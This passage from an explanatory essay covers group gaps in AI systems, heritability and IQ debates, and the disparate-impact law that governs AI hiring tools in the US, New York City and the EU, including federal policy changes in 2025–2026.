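Where a test finds no gap, the report should state how large a gap it could have missed. Jafta and colleagues' most realistic audit detected only about one in five unfair cities, so they consider a failure to flag a system weak evidence that it is fair. For a smaller group at the airport, the auditor could write:

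> We found no statistically significant difference between groups A and C. We tested 500 people in each group, at an error rate of about 5 percent, so we would probably have missed a gap smaller than 4 percentage points.

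## Must the cause of a gap be known before someone has to act?

The airport in the invented audit cut its gate's errors by installing new lamps, although nobody knew what caused the rest of the gap. The origin of a gap does not determine whether anyone can change it. A gap with an intrinsic cause need not be permanent, and one with an environmental cause need not be easy to close, though people often assume otherwise.

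### Heritable does not mean fixed

Children with phenylketonuria (PKU), an inherited disorder, get a faulty copy of a certain gene from both parents and cannot properly break down phenylalanine, a component of most proteins. Phenylalanine builds up in the blood and damages the developing brain, and most untreated children become severely intellectually disabled. Among children who all eat an ordinary diet, genes account for practically the whole difference between those with PKU and those without it. Yet doctors can prevent most of the damage, without changing the gene, by testing newborns' blood and starting affected babies on a diet low in phenylalanine.

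Nearsightedness is also highly heritable in twin studies, and glasses correct it without changing the genes or the eye. In 1979 the economist Arthur Goldberger used glasses to mock the idea that a high heritability for income would make policies to reduce inequality pointless. Nearsightedness has become far more common without a matching change in genes. In China, an estimated 10 to 20 percent of people were nearsighted in the 1950s, and sixty years later as many as 90 percent of teenagers and young adults were.

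The effects of an environmental cause can be much harder to undo. Replacing Flint's lead pipes protects children from future exposure, but it does not repair the harm lead has already done to their brains. Proving that lead caused part of an IQ gap would show how to prevent that part in the next generation, but not how to close it in the present one.

### Jensen's doubts about compensatory education

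Compensatory education means extra teaching and support for disadvantaged children, such as the preschool program Head Start, begun by the US government in 1965. Jensen's 1969 article opened with "Compensatory education has been tried and it apparently has failed." He argued that the programs rested on a mistaken belief that poor conditions caused most low IQ scores. He considered IQ highly heritable, so he expected better conditions to raise it only slightly, and he thought schools should teach basic skills directly instead of trying to raise IQ.

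Heritability supports a limited version of this argument. At the 80 percent heritability that Jensen favored, one standard deviation in conditions corresponds to 6.7 IQ points, so a program that improves a child's conditions by half a standard deviation should add about 3 points. At 30 percent, the same program should add about 6. These estimates hold only for changes in conditions that already vary among families. A twin study done before anyone invented the PKU diet could not have predicted the diet's effect. Jensen accepted that a heritable trait can change, so his pessimism also depended on the programs' record.

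That record is mixed. In the 1960s, the Perry Preschool Project in Ypsilanti, Michigan, assigned 123 poor Black children to either a preschool program or a comparison group. The program raised IQ scores at first, but the advantage largely disappeared within a few years, as Jensen would have expected. By age 40, however, 65 percent of the program group and 45 percent of the comparison group had finished high school, and the program group had higher earnings and fewer arrests. The study was small and covered one town, but it shows that a program can help people even if their IQ scores don't stay higher.

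Longer schooling seems to have a more lasting effect on IQ itself. In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined studies of more than 600,000 people and estimated that each additional year of education raises IQ by 1 to 5 points. Someone deciding whether to fund a program needs evidence like this about the program's effects, and the heritability of IQ is a poor substitute for it.

### What it costs to close a gap in an AI system

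How hard it is to close a gap in an AI system also depends more on the remedy than on whether the cause lies in the people or the system. A gap caused by harder inputs can be the easiest to close, even though "harder inputs" sounds more like an intrinsic cause than "bad training data" does.

| Cause of the gap | Possible remedy | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Dim lighting that obscures darker skin | Brighter lamps | Buying and fitting them |
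| One threshold for groups whose scores run higher or lower | A different threshold | May require knowing each person's group |
| Missing information, such as a blood test | Collect it for everyone | Staff time, and discomfort for patients |
| Too few training examples from a group | Collect more and retrain | Usually only the developer can do it |
| Biased labels | Relabel the cases | Correct answers may not exist on record |

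Even a threshold, which is easy to change, can be subject to legal limits. Since 1991, US law has barred employers from adjusting job test scores, or using different cutoff scores, based on race or sex. An employer whose hiring test gives one group lower scores must therefore look for a better test.

Some responses to a gap help whatever its cause. Suppose 50,000 travelers from group B use the original airport gate each month. At an error rate of 4.4 percent, it wrongly rejects 2,200 of them. If the airport investigates for six months before it does anything, the gate will wrongly reject 13,200 travelers in that time. Sending rejected travelers to a staffed desk with a short line would reduce the harm immediately, whether the cause is the lamps, old photographs or training data. It would not make the gate more accurate, so the investigation should continue.

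Other responses can do harm if the diagnosis is wrong. Loosening the gate's threshold would let through more genuine travelers but also more impostors. An auditor should therefore ask for stronger evidence before recommending a remedy that is expensive, hard to reverse or harmful to others.

A study of pay at the ride-hailing company Uber helps show which knowledge is useful for choosing a remedy. Cook and colleagues found in 2018 that women drivers earned 7 percent less per active hour than men. They attributed the whole gap to where people drove, how long they had driven for Uber and how fast they drove, and did not regard any of these as discrimination. The textbook chapter *A broader view of discrimination* argues that all three could be. For example, women may quit sooner because riders harass them, and may avoid higher-paying areas because they are less safe there.

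The chapter points out that Uber could act without settling the dispute. It could make harassment easier to report, warn drivers who speed, and teach new drivers the strategies that experienced ones use. To choose these remedies, Uber needs to know that speed and experience affect pay, but not whether men are innately more inclined to drive fast.

### The disparate-impact test in US law

US employment law has long made a similar distinction. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, an employer can be liable for disparate impact if a neutral-looking practice disproportionately harms a protected group and the employer lacks adequate justification for it. The Supreme Court established this in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a case about an intelligence test.

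Duke Power required a high school diploma or a passing score on a standardized intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black workers disproportionately, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company. It held that Congress wanted to remove "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers to employment". The Court mentioned that Black workers had long received an inferior education in segregated schools, but its decision depended on whether the requirements measured fitness for the job.

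Congress wrote the test into the statute in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that is highly critical of the test, sets out its steps:

1. The person complaining shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity.
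3. The person complaining can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

Suppose an AI screening tool passes 60 of 100 applicants from group A and 30 of 100 from group B, so group B's selection rate is half of group A's. Federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of disparate impact, so the employer would have to justify the tool. If the employer shows that the tool predicts job performance, an applicant might point to another tool that predicts performance equally well but passes 50 from group A and 42 from group B, a ratio of 0.84.

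The first step requires showing that the practice caused the difference in who got hired, but not why group B scored lower. The reason for the gap can matter at the second step. If the tool was trained on ratings from managers who underrated group B, its scores may not measure what the job requires, and the employer may lose. But if the groups really differ in a skill the job needs, the employer can defend the tool whether the difference comes from genes, poor schools or lead exposure.

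*A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) applies this test to AI. Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, writes that the question for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. That can be difficult to answer when the labels are biased, as with the hospital's cost model.

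### The federal retreat

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority and to repeal or amend regulations that impose liability for disparate impact. Taft's *Executive Order 14281* explains that the order cannot change the statute or court rulings, so workers can still sue private employers. By the end of September 2025 the EEOC had closed all its pending disparate-impact charges, according to Lexology Pro's *Uncertain future of disparate impact*.

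In December 2025 the Justice Department ended disparate-impact liability under its rules for organizations that receive federal money. The National Law Review notes that the rule still allows statistics on unequal outcomes as evidence of intentional discrimination. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau adopted a rule dropping disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026).

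In a June 2026 opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel declared the EEOC's approach to Title VII unconstitutional, arguing mainly that fear of liability pushes employers to make decisions by race. It cited New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that the city had broken the law, because it lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact.

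The opinion would make the test much easier for employers to pass. It presumes that aptitude tests are job related and would hold employers liable only for practices with no plausible connection to the job. It would also require anyone challenging a practice to prove that the practice, "not external factors or other employer practices", caused the disparity.

That last requirement could make the origin of a gap matter much more. An employer might argue that unequal schooling caused the difference in hiring and that its test only measured the effects. Duke Power could have made the same argument about North Carolina's segregated schools. The opinion does not extend the requirement that far. It explains *Griggs* partly by the serious risk of intentional discrimination in that case, since the company introduced its written test requirement on the day Title VII took effect.

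Sullivan & Cromwell notes that the opinion does not amend Title VII or bind courts. The EEOC has also moved to withdraw the 1978 guidelines, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. Private suits remain possible, and Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) describes an opening for suits that challenge hiring technology.

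Employers therefore face risks whether or not they act on a gap. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion complicates their decisions about whether to keep testing hiring tools for unintended bias. The opinion also treats changing a neutral practice to alter the racial balance as intentional discrimination. An employer who replaces a tool because an audit showed that it misjudges applicants has a better defense than one who replaces it because too few members of a group passed. Employers now have more reason to find out what causes a gap, even though the statute does not require it.

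### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City requires employers to have certain automated tools audited, but not to identify the cause of any gap. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool in advance.

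The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. For a tool that selects people, the ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. For the screening tool above, it would be 30 ÷ 60, or 0.5. The law sets no minimum, so the employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool. The audit does not have to check whether the tool predicts job performance, whether its labels are sound, or why the groups' rates differ.

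A candidate could still use the ratio in a lawsuit. Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate Impact Liability* points out that New York City's Human Rights Law has its own disparate-impact provisions, and the federal retreat does not repeal city law.

Enforcement of Local Law 144 has been weak. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

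### Data duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act directs developers toward one possible cause of a gap, the data. Article 10 applies to high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, education and credit. Developers must examine their training, validation and test data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent and reduce them. The data must be sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Developers must also identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance.

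The duties in Article 10 apply before anyone has measured a gap in the finished system. They would cover the cost records that understated illness in group B, and a face dataset with too few people from one region. They would not necessarily help a developer find a badly placed threshold or dim lamps at one airport. They also do not require the developer to explain why groups differ in the world. A difference in disease rates between two groups may be accurate, in which case removing it would make the data worse.

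These duties do not bind developers yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For high-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the duties are postponed to 2028. Meanwhile, existing EU law against indirect discrimination still applies. Like the disparate-impact test, it requires a neutral practice that disadvantages a group to pursue a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

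The amendment also widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Developers need this because they cannot measure a gap between groups without knowing who belongs to each group, and EU privacy law restricts the use of data on race and health.

### Does assuming equal ability cause discrimination?

Some critics think rules that treat a gap as a warning sign are themselves harmful. In *The Equality Paradox*, Tezuka (2026) argues that the assumption that all groups have equal average ability has become a major cause of racial discrimination in the United States. Tezuka reasons that people who assume this will blame every unequal outcome on racism or privilege, see the success of high-scoring groups as unearned, and feel entitled to penalize it. Tezuka, who writes under a pseudonym, takes no position on whether genes contribute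 to the gaps.

Tezuka's main example is Harvard. One analysis found that an Asian American applicant's chance of admission was 19 percent lower than that of a white applicant with equal qualifications. Harvard also rated Asian Americans lower on traits such as likability and courage. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled Harvard's use of race in admissions unlawful. Tezuka compares this to "privilege trainings" where Jewish students at Harvard reported being told that being Jewish gave them extra privilege. In both cases, Tezuka argues, people who refused to consider differences in average ability explained a group's success with an insulting stereotype.

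Tezuka is right that success doesn't prove wrongdoing any more than a low score proves inferiority. Both inferences draw a conclusion about the cause from the gap alone. But someone can reject them without accepting the rest of Tezuka's argument.

"Equal ability" can mean equal skills now or equal potential at birth. Most defenders of the environmental explanation accept that current skills differ, so they can explain why one group has better exam results without blaming that group. Blame comes from the further claim that discrimination causes every unequal outcome, and an auditor can reject that claim without studying group differences in intelligence.

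Belief in unequal ability has also not always protected successful groups. In the 1920s, when many psychologists thought that intelligence differed innately between races, Harvard's president, Abbott Lawrence Lowell, set out to reduce the number of Jewish students, and the university began giving weight to "character" in admissions. This resembles the personality ratings that Tezuka criticizes, although the assumption about ability was then the opposite.

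Tezuka also does not show that the assumption of equality motivated Harvard's ratings. Harvard defended its policy as a way to get the educational benefits of a diverse student body, a goal people can hold whatever they believe about average ability. The courts that struck down the policies Tezuka describes ruled that governments and universities had treated individuals unequally because of their race, so they did not need to decide whether groups differ in intelligence.

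The best case for Tezuka's view comes from the death penalty. In 2002 the Supreme Court barred the execution of people with intellectual disabilities, which experts usually diagnose partly from an IQ of about 70 or below. Some prosecution experts have since argued that tests underestimate Black and Hispanic defendants and added points to their scores. In Tezuka's example, adding 10 to 15 points to a defendant's score of 63 raises it to between 73 and 78. He could then face execution, while a white defendant who also scored 63 could not. Ramiro Hernandez, a Mexican American whose measured IQ scores included 52, 54 and 57, was executed after an expert who had never met him raised his score to 70.

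Here an untested assumption of equality did serious harm to members of lower-scoring groups. The environmental explanation does not support the adjustment. If poverty or lead lowered a defendant's ability, the disability is real, and he is no more culpable than someone who inherited it. Only evidence that the test understated his own ability would justify a higher score. Wicherts and Dolan found such evidence in the Dutch children's test, but for a group rather than an individual. According to Tezuka, the experts who added 10 to 15 points usually offered no data.
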